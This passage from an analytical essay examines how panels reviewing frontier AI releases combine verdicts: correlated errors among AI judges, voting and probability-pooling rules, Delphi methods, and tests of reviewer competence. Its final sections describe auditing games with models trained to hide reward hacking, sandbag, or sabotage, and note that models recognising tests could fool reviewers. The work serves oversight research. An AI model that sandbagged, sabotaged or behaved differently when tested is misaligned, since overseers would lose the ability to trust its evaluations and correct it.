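and no odd-sized panel can get below this figure. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it is about 11.7%. One reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three 16.1%, and a majority of five 14.7%. Even an unlimited number of these reviewers would do worse than three with independent errors, whose majority is wrong 10.4% of the time.

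This floor is lower than the 20% in the opinion-leader example, even though the votes are slightly more correlated. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation between votes of about 0.29, compared with 0.25 in that example. We therefore can't work out how reliable a large panel is just from how often pairs of reviewers err together.

Shared errors also change how many approvals a panel should require. The table compares five reviewers whose errors are independent with five whose errors have a latent correlation of 0.5. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time.

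| Approvals required | Unacceptable releases approved: independent errors | Unacceptable releases approved: latent correlation 0.5 | Acceptable releases rejected: independent errors | Acceptable releases rejected: latent correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 14.7% | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 7.0% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 2.4% | 67.2% | 48.8% |

When reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, requiring unanimity gives much less protection than when their errors are independent. It also rejects fewer acceptable releases, because the reviewers tend to be right together as well. If one release in ten is unacceptable, the releases that all five reviewers approve include about 193 acceptable ones for each unacceptable one, compared with 9,216 if errors are independent. At that rate, if a false approval is 90 times as bad as a false rejection, the best rule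 changes from requiring four approvals to requiring five. If it is 900 times as bad, the panel should not approve any release based on these votes alone.

These figures assume that reviewers' errors are equally correlated on acceptable and unacceptable releases. Li and Hai also consider a stronger correlation on unacceptable ones. In one of their examples, a unanimous vote by nine members is weaker evidence that a proposal is good than a vote of eight to one. This would make sense if reviewers tended to have a few unrelated doubts about acceptable models but were all fooled by a deceptive one. The Sanhedrin's rule about unanimous convictions was based on the same concern.

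### How strongly do AI judges share errors?

Nobody has published a measurement of the latent correlation between organisations that review frontier models. There is much more evidence about language models used as judges, because researchers can test them on thousands of cases with known answers.

The 28 models in Li and Hai's experiment judged 1,557 items: 400 factual claims, 400 maths solutions (half with a planted arithmetic mistake), 357 short programs (157 with a planted bug), and 400 answers to questions about which misconceptions are common. Twenty of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other eight included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model judged every item four times, giving 174,384 votes.

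Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.58 on acceptable items and 0.60 on unacceptable ones. If reviewers who are each right 80% of the time had a correlation of 0.60, their majority would be wrong at least 13.9% of the time, however many reviewers there were. But the correlations varied widely, from about 0.24 to 0.85 after leaving out the lowest and highest 5%. Across that range, an unlimited panel of these reviewers would still have between 21% and 90% of a single reviewer's error rate.

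Taking the majority of three answers from the same model was hardly better than taking one, because the median latent correlation between its answers was 1.00. Increasing a panel of different models from 3 to 25 reduced the average loss by between a tenth and a fifth in three of the tasks, but slightly increased it in mathematics.

Li and Hai also tested whether considering correlations as well as costs would help them choose a better voting rule. Choosing the required number of approvals by cost alone reduced the average loss from 60.25 with simple majorities to 52.50, on a scale where rejecting everything scores 100. Adding the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77, so more than four-fifths of the improvement came from considering costs. The correlations changed the recommended number of approvals in 41% of cases, but the two rules must often have performed about equally well.

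The correlations were more useful for predicting how well a panel would do. Li and Hai's model explained about 97% of the variation in loss on new items when it included the correlations, compared with 84% when it treated errors as independent. Measuring shared errors may therefore help an organiser more in deciding how far to trust a panel than in choosing a voting rule.

These results are limited because the new items came from the same four tasks as the old ones, and many of the estimated correlations needed statistical corrections. In the main experiment, the models also had to answer in one word without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let them reason, the estimated correlations on unacceptable items fell for the open-weight models in all four tasks, though the fall in mathematics could have been due to chance. For the frontier models, only two tasks had enough data for this comparison,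 and neither showed a clear change.

Other studies use ordinary correlations between errors, so their figures are not directly comparable with latent ones. They often convert the average correlation, r, into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences are logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% if their errors had been independent, and the best single model did about as well as the majority. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Across four datasets, the methods that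 gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy.

Stronger models seem to share more of their errors, so using them as reviewers doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

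*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in recent frontier models. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were worth about 1.4 judges. The researchers could not identify the cause. Adjusting for how difficult the items were for weaker models made almost no difference on this dataset. Better training may remove the mistakes peculiar to each model and leave the ones they share.

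Including weaker models for variety does not always make a panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier models from different companies were right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. The effective number of judges measures how much their evidence overlaps, and cannot by itself predict which panel will be more accurate.

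### What can we infer about human reviewers?

We can't infer from the experiments with AI judges how strongly human reviewers' errors are correlated. The models gave short verdicts on material that others had selected. Reviewers at METR or Apollo can choose what to examine, ask an engineer a follow-up question, or decline to give a verdict. This might make their errors less similar. But human reviewers of the same release may share a deadline and a developer's account of its own safeguards, which could make their errors more similar.

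Kohli does compare the AI judges with people. The sentence pairs came with labels from 100 human annotators, and samples of ten labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges. But this estimate draws labels at random from a pool and doesn't follow individuals across items. The study also treats the answer that most of the 100 people chose as correct, so if most of them made the same mistake, AI judges that disagreed would be marked wrong. The comparison therefore can't detect the shared human errors that matter most here.

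People who work separately can make the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Engineers had hoped that such versions could back one another up, much as several reviewers are supposed to.

Findings about AI judges apply most directly when human reviewers use AI tools. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers. Sometimes it especially overrates models from its own company. An evaluator who uses one frontier model to read another's transcripts may therefore miss the faults the two models share, and so may a second evaluator who uses a third model.

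People who read the verdicts can make the problem worse by overlooking what the reviewers have in common. Sasahara and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which people who received potentially misleading evidence often treated correlated signals as independent. A minister who hears that five organisations have approved a model might easily do the same.

Unusually frequent agreement can be a sign that reviewers are making the same mistakes. Five reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would be unanimous on about 33% of releases if their errors were independent, and on about 54% if their errors had a latent correlation of 0.5. Sasahara and colleagues suggest treating a shortage of dissent as evidence of shared errors, after allowing for easy cases and differences in competence. That allowance is difficult to make, because independent reviewers who were each right 88% of the time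 would also be unanimous on about 53% of releases. A panel that rarely disagrees may therefore be highly accurate or may be sharing errors.

### What would make errors less similar?

The easiest remedy is for reviewers to submit sealed first judgements, which nobody opens until everyone has finished. This prevents them from following a leader. In the earlier example, it would reduce the error rate of a majority vote of five reviewers from 14.3% to 5.8%. It would not prevent errors caused by a faulty set of records.

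Once reviewers have submitted their first judgements under seal, they have good reason to share what they found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sharing sources makes members of a group more alike, but also gives each of them more information. Because the first judgements were sealed, organisers have a record of what each reviewer thought separately, and can see whether the reviewers agreed from the start or only after one of them had spoken.

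Reviewers can make a bigger difference by collecting different evidence about the same claim. To judge whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, one reviewer could read the developer's argument and interview staff, another could run new tests, and a third could examine records of what the model did during months of internal use. All three could still correct one another's verdicts, which they couldn't do if each reviewed a separate claim. If collecting different evidence reduced the latent correlation from 0.5 to 0.25, a majority of five would be wrong about 10.8% of the time instead of 14.7%. If the correlation stayed at 0.5, adding more reviewers could never bring the figure below 11.7%.

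Some of these sources must be hard for the model to influence. Three organisations' tests might all fail if the model recognises tests, but records of ordinary use could show how it behaves when it doesn't detect one. Analysing the model's internal workings, as Goodfire does, might also help, though this can fail in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum's argument for using several methods is strongest when one method would still work under conditions that make another fail.

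Review methods that look different can still have the same faults. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these other judges, even when they could put more effort into the task. The study could not separate several possible causes, including overly literal reading, similar training, and disagreement among the people whose ratings served as the standard. An organiser should therefore test two methods on cases where one is known to fail before relying on them to check each other.

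Buying AI tools from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes either. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between judges from the same provider (0.40). In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of judges from different companies. Evaluators might get more variety by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI tool marked as harmless.

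Funding reviewers from different sources can help if they share a reason to be lenient, such as fear of losing the same client. It can't help with an honest mistake that comes from incomplete records. Even two reviewers with the same funder might catch that mistake if one of them could collect its own records. However, reviewers need the developer's permission to get most of the evidence about internal use, so the developer decides how different their sources can be.

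## How can reviewers' reasons and probabilities be combined?

So far, each reviewer in the example has only approved or rejected a release. Reviewers also have reasons for their verdicts and some idea of how sure they are. A panel loses useful information if it ignores these, but if it uses them, it may contradict itself by accepting every step of an argument and still rejecting the conclusion.

### Voting on the claims or on the release

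Suppose a release is acceptable only if three claims are true: the safeguards resist misuse, the model has no harmful aims of its own, and monitoring would catch failures. Three reviewers each doubt a different claim.

| | Safeguards resist misuse | No harmful aims | Monitoring catches failures | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
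| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reject |

If the panel votes on each claim separately, every claim passes by two votes to one and the release goes ahead. But all three reviewers reject the release if they vote on it directly, and none of them has made a mistake in logic.

In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, now called the doctrinal paradox or *discursive dilemma*, for courts with several judges. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1922 and 1952. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting method that meets a few natural conditions can always avoid such contradictions. A panel therefore has to decide in advance which vote counts.

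Voting on claims is the more permissive rule. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that votes on the claims would pass whenever a vote on the conclusion does. Everyone who approves the release must accept all three claims, so each claim has at least as many supporters as the release.

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the accuracy of voting on the claims and voting on the conclusion under Condorcet's assumptions. Their example is a university department that should give a lecturer tenure only if both the teaching and the research are good enough. Voting on the claims is usually more accurate. Voting on the conclusion can do better if the group is small, its members are not very competent, and the claims are often false, because some mistakes then happen to lead to the right conclusion. For instance, a reviewer who wrongly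 distrusts the monitoring may correctly reject a release whose safeguards are too weak.

If a correct verdict counts only when the panel reaches it for the right reasons, voting on the claims is always better. This matters for AI models because a rejection usually leads to repairs, and a developer that is told only about the monitoring will not fix the weak safeguards.

The same method works for the five reviewers and three claims. Suppose that each reviewer judges each claim correctly 80% of the time, that errors are independent, and that an unacceptable release has one false claim.

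| Rule | Acceptable releases approved | Unacceptable releases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each claim | 84% | 5.1% |
| Majority on the release | 52% | 1.7% |
| Two of five approve the release | 83% | 12.6% |

A majority vote on the release is stricter than voting on the claims, mainly because a reviewer who judges three claims has three chances to find a fault that isn't there. If the release needs only two approvals, about as many acceptable releases pass as when the panel votes on the claims, but more than twice as many unacceptable ones do. So voting on the claims is more accurate here as well as more lenient. A panel that finds it too lenient can require four votes for each claim.

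Knowing the reviewers' reasons can also change what their verdicts imply. Suppose that each of the three reviewers in the first table is right about each claim 80% of the time, that one release in ten is unacceptable, and that the three claims fail independently and equally often. Given only that all three reviewers rejected the release, the chance that it is unacceptable is about 39%. That chance falls to about 2.6% if we also know that each reviewer doubted a different claim, because the other two reviewers accepted each doubted claim.

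That conclusion depends on the reviewers being equally good at judging all three claims. If each doubter is the panel's specialist on the claim they doubt and is right about it 90% of the time, while the other two reviewers are right 60% of the time, the chance is about 33%. A panel that votes on claims should therefore record which reviewers are experts on each claim and give their votes on that claim more weight.

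Reviewers should also be able to say that the list of claims is incomplete. A reviewer may accept all three claims and still object because criminals could steal the model. A ballot that includes only the developer's claims would not record that objection.

### From votes to probabilities

Even if a majority of reviewers accepts each claim, it may not be likely that all the claims are true, because small doubts about each one add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through part of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. They add that this might be easier if several different arguments supported the same claim.

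Reviewers who give probabilities will usually disagree, so the panel needs a way to combine their figures. Suppose three reviewers estimate the chance that a release will lead to a serious attack within a year at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. *Linear pooling* takes the average, 3.7%. The *geometric mean of odds* converts the estimates to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, multiplies them and takes the cube root, which gives odds of about 1 to 96, or a probability of about 1.0%. If the panel had agreed to reject anything above 2%, it would reject this release under linear pooling but not under the geometric mean of odds.

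The average of the three reviewers' probabilities is the right estimate of the chance of an attack if the panel thinks that one reviewer understands the danger correctly and that each is equally likely to be that reviewer. For example, one may think the model gives attackers nothing new, while another thinks it replaces a skill they lack.

The geometric mean is easier to defend when reviewers have much the same evidence and differ because of errors of judgement, and those errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the geometric mean is exact when, for example, two reports repeat the same evidence.

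The geometric mean also treats new evidence consistently. Suppose testers find a flaw that multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. With the geometric mean, the panel's estimate rises to 9.4% whether the reviewers update their own estimates first or the panel updates the pooled one. With the average, it rises to 21% if the reviewers update first and 28% if they pool first. Baccelli and Stewart argue that geometric pooling is therefore the better way to learn from other people's opinions in some situations, at least by the standards of Bayesian reasoning (the theory of how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence).

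But the geometric mean gives a lot of influence to anyone who reports a tiny probability, a weakness that *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) also notes. If the most optimistic reviewer said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pooled estimate would fall from 1.0% to 0.1%, while the average would hardly change. A reviewer who reported zero would reduce the panel's estimate to zero. The average gives a lot of influence to high estimates instead, and the 10% estimate accounts for nine-tenths of the 3.7% average.

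The arithmetic mean seems the safer default for rare catastrophes. Reviewers can easily overlook a route to harm, and with the geometric mean, very low estimates from confident reviewers who missed it can outweigh a higher estimate from someone who noticed it. A panel should choose its formula before anyone gives an estimate, and publish the individual estimates along with the combined one.

### When should a panel be more confident than its members?

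Sometimes both formulas give probabilities that are not extreme enough. In an example from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see one toss come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. The right combined estimate is three-quarters if they saw different tosses, because there have then been two heads, but it is still two-thirds if they saw the same toss.

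Moving a pooled estimate further in the direction of the evidence is called *extremising*. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that a panel should extremise more when its experts' information overlaps less. It describes pooling the log-odds and then extremising as one of the best methods. This method has improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds another argument, which applies to averaged probabilities. A reviewer who should say 1% can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by much more, so random errors push the average towards 50%. This bias arguably doesn't affect the mean of the log-odds.

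To combine reviewers' estimates of a rare harm, it is essential to know what they estimated before seeing the evidence. Suppose two reviewers with different evidence both estimate a risk at 2%. If both started at 10%, each found reassuring evidence, and their combined estimate should be about 0.4%. But it should be about 29% if both started at 0.1%, because each then found alarming evidence. A formula that only pushes estimates away from 50% would give a figure below 2% in both cases. Reviewers should therefore state their starting estimates as well as their final ones.

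*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, for one common pooling formula, extremising the combined probability slightly (moving it closer to 0 or 1) is more likely to help than to harm. But *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the more information experts share, the less a panel should extremise, and that it should sometimes move the estimate the other way. Reviewers of frontier models share a lot of evidence, so a panel that extremised a low estimate could easily count the same reassuring document several times. Listing the evidence behind each estimate would be a better first step than choosing how far to extremise.

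### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

A panel could test its members instead of treating all their estimates equally. The best-known way of doing this is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Organisations have used it to assess nuclear safety, ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Experts estimate the quantities that the organisers want to know, and also answer test questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For one test question in a study, 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. For each question in both sets, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

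The model scores experts on *statistical accuracy* and *informativeness*. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible an expert's hits and misses would be if the stated ranges were right. An expert with accurate 90% ranges would miss four or more of ten answers only about 1.3% of the time, so four misses would mean a low score. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ones. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight, and experts below a cut-off for accuracy get no weight. The organisers then take a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions.

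Such tests are useful because experts in a subject can still judge uncertainty badly. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They calculated the experts' weights from about 80% of the questions in each study and tested the weights on the rest. Weighted panels scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The weighted panels scored better because their ranges were narrower, although their statistical accuracy was slightly lower. They did best when a study had one outstanding expert.

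Much of the improvement doesn't require weights, so a panel without good test questions can still gain a lot by asking experts for ranges. Averaging only the experts' middle estimates gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted panels, and 1.46 times as large as those of panels that combined whole distributions with equal weights. In the beef study, where the true answer was 200, the middle estimates averaged 533, while both ways of combining the distributions came close to 200.

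Cooke wrote or co-wrote most of this evidence, and others have been less convinced. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the dispute. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Weighted panels did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) applied the same approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference between weighted and equally weighted panels, though Lin and Cheng had earlier found one with 28 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that this approach is biased against weighting, because removing a question gives more weight to experts who did badly on it. They also report unexplained differences between Lin and Cheng's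 figures and those from the standard software.

The reply about bias is reasonable, and the later results are hard to attribute to luck. But all these tests use one set of test questions to predict answers to others. The quantities a study set out to estimate are rarely observed, so there is little evidence on whether skill carries over to them. The method is also "fairly demanding", as Hanea and Nane write in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

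### What could serve as test questions for rare AI harms?

Waiting for catastrophes would not show which reviewers estimate risk well. Suppose one reviewer puts the risk of catastrophe from each release at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. If 100 releases pass without a catastrophe, the odds that the second reviewer is right rather than the first rise only by a factor of about 2.5.

Organisers could instead ask about events common enough to count. How many of 200 new attempts to get past the safeguards will succeed? What share of planted sabotage attempts will the monitors flag? How many serious flaws will outsiders report in the first 60 days after launch? Reviewers could answer before the tests begin, and the results would arrive within weeks.

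Breaking a risk into parts produces more questions of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. An organiser could score experts against past data on some of these quantities, but there is much less data on hidden aims in a model.

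A reviewer who does well on test questions, for example by accurately predicting that 12 of 200 attacks will get through, may be no better than anyone else at judging a danger of one in 10,000. It would be reasonable to use test questions to exclude people who are badly overconfident about ordinary failures, but good answers couldn't show that anyone's estimates of extinction risk are reliable.

### Should reviewers talk to each other?

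Reviewers can't correct each other's oversights if they work separately, but they may influence each other too much if they talk. An *information cascade* is an extreme case of such influence. Suppose the five reviewers announce their verdicts in turn, each taking earlier verdicts into account, and acceptable and unacceptable releases are equally common. If the first two agree, the third should give the same verdict even if their own findings support the opposite verdict, since two findings outweigh one. The fourth and fifth reviewers are then in the same position as the third.

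The majority would then be wrong 7.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for separate verdicts. The greater harm is that unanimity would be much weaker evidence that a verdict is right. The first two reviewers would agree 68% of the time, and the other three would then reasonably follow them, adding no information. Of the resulting unanimous verdicts, 5.9% would be wrong, compared with only about 0.1% if the five had voted separately.

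Experiments have produced such cascades. In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had volunteers guess in turn which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from, and many repeated earlier guesses even when their own evidence pointed to the other urn. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, people saw others' answers to factual questions, and their answers became more similar but the group did not become more accurate.

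The *Delphi method* is designed to keep the benefits of discussion while reducing the pressure to conform. Experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their answers over several rounds. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups usually did better than both ordinary discussion groups and averages of separate estimates. But many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about specialists judging an unfamiliar danger.

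*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. After the last round, they still disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Saeri and colleagues say the method exposed these disagreements but didn't resolve them. They also warn that their experts were not proven forecasters and may have been more worried about AI than most of their peers.

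The *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a live discussion. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, experts first work alone, studying the material and writing down their estimates and reasons. They then discuss the points on which they differ most and make a second private estimate. The organisers combine the results.

Murray and colleagues tried this with nine cybersecurity experts. For each quantity, the experts gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's view, but others hardly did. One expert apparently ignored the figure for attackers without AI and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was only a third of it. Written reasons and discussion give colleagues a chance to catch such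 mistakes, which an average would hide. But the study had no true answers to compare the estimates with, so it can't show whether discussion made them more accurate.

Language models could make these procedures cheaper. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses them for every role, including the mediator, which lets researchers repeat an exercise while changing one piece of evidence. In Murray and colleagues' study, simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. They also disagreed less with one another, perhaps because all five were the same model playing different characters. They may be useful for finding which evidence matters most, but they shouldn't count as five more reviewers.

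### A procedure for a panel

A panel could combine these methods in five steps.

1. The panel agrees on the claims that must hold, the limit on risk, and the formula for pooling estimates. The case for this step is logical, since the same opinions can lead to opposite decisions under different rules.
2. Each reviewer privately records a starting estimate, a probability and range for each claim, the evidence behind them, and any danger that the claims leave out. The experiments on cascades support keeping these records private, and the classical model's results support asking for ranges.
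3. The reviewers exchange their reasons without names and discuss the largest differences. The Delphi experiments give this step some support, though in a small field people may recognise one another's arguments.
4. Each reviewer privately revises the estimates and writes down what prompted any change. Both Delphi and IDEA include private revision. The written explanation is an untested addition, meant to help readers distinguish new evidence from deference to colleagues.
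5. The panel reports both rounds of estimates, the pooled result, and any dissent in the dissenter's own words. A dissent should name the disputed claim, the evidence, and a finding that would change the reviewer's mind.

The last step, reporting written dissent alongside the group's estimate, is supported more by argument than by experiments. An official who reads only "about 1%" can't know that one reviewer said 10%, or that this reviewer would accept the release if the monitors passed one further test. An official who also reads the dissent can order that test. Written dissent also lets a reviewer move towards the group's estimate without dropping the objection.

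Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert for a single type of attack, and say that such an exercise takes weeks or months. A panel with only a few days before a launch could still collect private estimates on every claim, then discuss only the one or two claims where the estimates differ most.

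## How can anyone tell whether a reviewer is competent?

Every calculation so far has started from an assumed level of competence. For real reviewers of frontier models, somebody would have to measure it. Checking how their past verdicts turned out, which is the obvious method, reveals very little.

Catastrophes are rare even after bad decisions. If an unacceptable release has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, a reviewer from the example, who approves 20 unacceptable releases out of 1,000 reviewed, has an 82% chance of a clean record. A reviewer who approved everything would let through all 100 unacceptable releases and still have a 37% chance of a clean record. So a clean record over 1,000 releases would only slightly more than double the odds that the reviewer was the careful one rather than the one who approved everything.

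Rejected releases don't show whether a reviewer was right, because nobody sees what those models would have done. Similarly, a bank learns which borrowers default, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

A short period of safe use is also limited evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cited weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence in favour of Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence against a fault that would appear every day, but a model that would sabotage its developer only when a rare opportunity arose could look just as safe for the first few weeks.

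### Planting a flaw for reviewers to find

Researchers can avoid these problems by making models with known faults. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the answer, so they can mark the auditors' work.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developer wanted, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The game didn't include a harmless model, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

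Success in this game seems to depend heavily on access. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents took on the same challenge. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and for searching its training data were key to winning, and a reviewer who can only question a finished model has neither.

A single agent found the objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A majority vote would have done worse than a single agent, because most agents miss the objective. Reviewers looking for a flaw need to share evidence, since one good discovery can be enough.

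The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which auditors could miss a deceptive model or wrongly accuse a harmless one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two of them *sandbagged*, meaning they did worse on some tests than they were able to. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them distracting habits such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, without retraining them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones.

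The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still misjudged three of the five models, which is worse than the average result of tossing a coin. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, current methods may not detect sandbagging reliably, and the more promising ones need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

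Anthropic had better results when it tested its own pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours and an AI auditing agent, and he sorted all five models correctly.

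The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and almost always flagged the sabotage when assessing them individually. But many transcripts showed milder misbehaviour, and when the agent summarised them all, it lost the clearest evidence against two of the saboteurs. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

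These saboteurs were easier to catch than the UK institute's models, because nobody had trained them to avoid detection. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made them harder to clear.

Sheshadri and colleagues show how much an auditor's success can vary with the kind of flaw. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Its success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models, ranging from 22.2% on the hardest type to 51.3% on the easiest, averaged over all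 the tools.

One tool, which gave the agent transcripts from another automated auditor, made it slightly worse overall but also changed which flaws it found. With the tool, the agent recognised models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But it recognised models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. A single competence score would hide this difference, which is a good reason to have agents with and without the tool on a panel.

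### How could these tests measure both error rates?

Organisers could test a reviewer's competence with a mix of flawed and sound models, without revealing how many of each there are. The share of flawed models that the reviewer passes estimates the rate of false approval, and the share of sound models that the reviewer fails estimates the rate of false rejection.

Such tests would need many more models than anyone has used so far. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate error rates from one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a trial game. A reviewer who catches three out of three flawed models could still have a true success rate as low as 29%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. If the reviewer caught 40 out of 50, the interval would run from about 66% to 90%. A reviewer would have to catch 59 flawed models in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss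 fewer than one in 20.

Testing a reviewer on 50 flawed models and 50 sound ones would take one person nearly two years if each model took 32 person-hours, as in the first phase of the UK institute's game.

The share of flawed models in a test can also distort the results. If reviewers know that half the models are flawed, they will probably be more suspicious than in their normal work, where perhaps one in ten is flawed. They would then approve fewer flawed models and reject more sound ones than usual. Organisers could make one in ten models flawed, which would be more realistic, but they would need 500 models to include 50 flawed ones.

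If several reviewers took the same test, organisers could also measure how often they made the same mistakes. That measurement is missing for the organisations that review frontier models. For example, two reviewers who each miss 20 of 100 flawed models would miss about 4 of the same models if their errors were independent, and about 9 if their errors had a latent correlation of 0.5.

AI auditors are much easier to test than human ones. A human auditor can't replay a game after learning the answer, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. Sheshadri and colleagues could run their agent 16 times on every model with every set of tools. But Anthropic found that agents sometimes struggle in ways people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation. The agents' scores are therefore better evidence about auditing tools than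 about the staff of METR or Apollo.

### Do test results predict what happens in real use?

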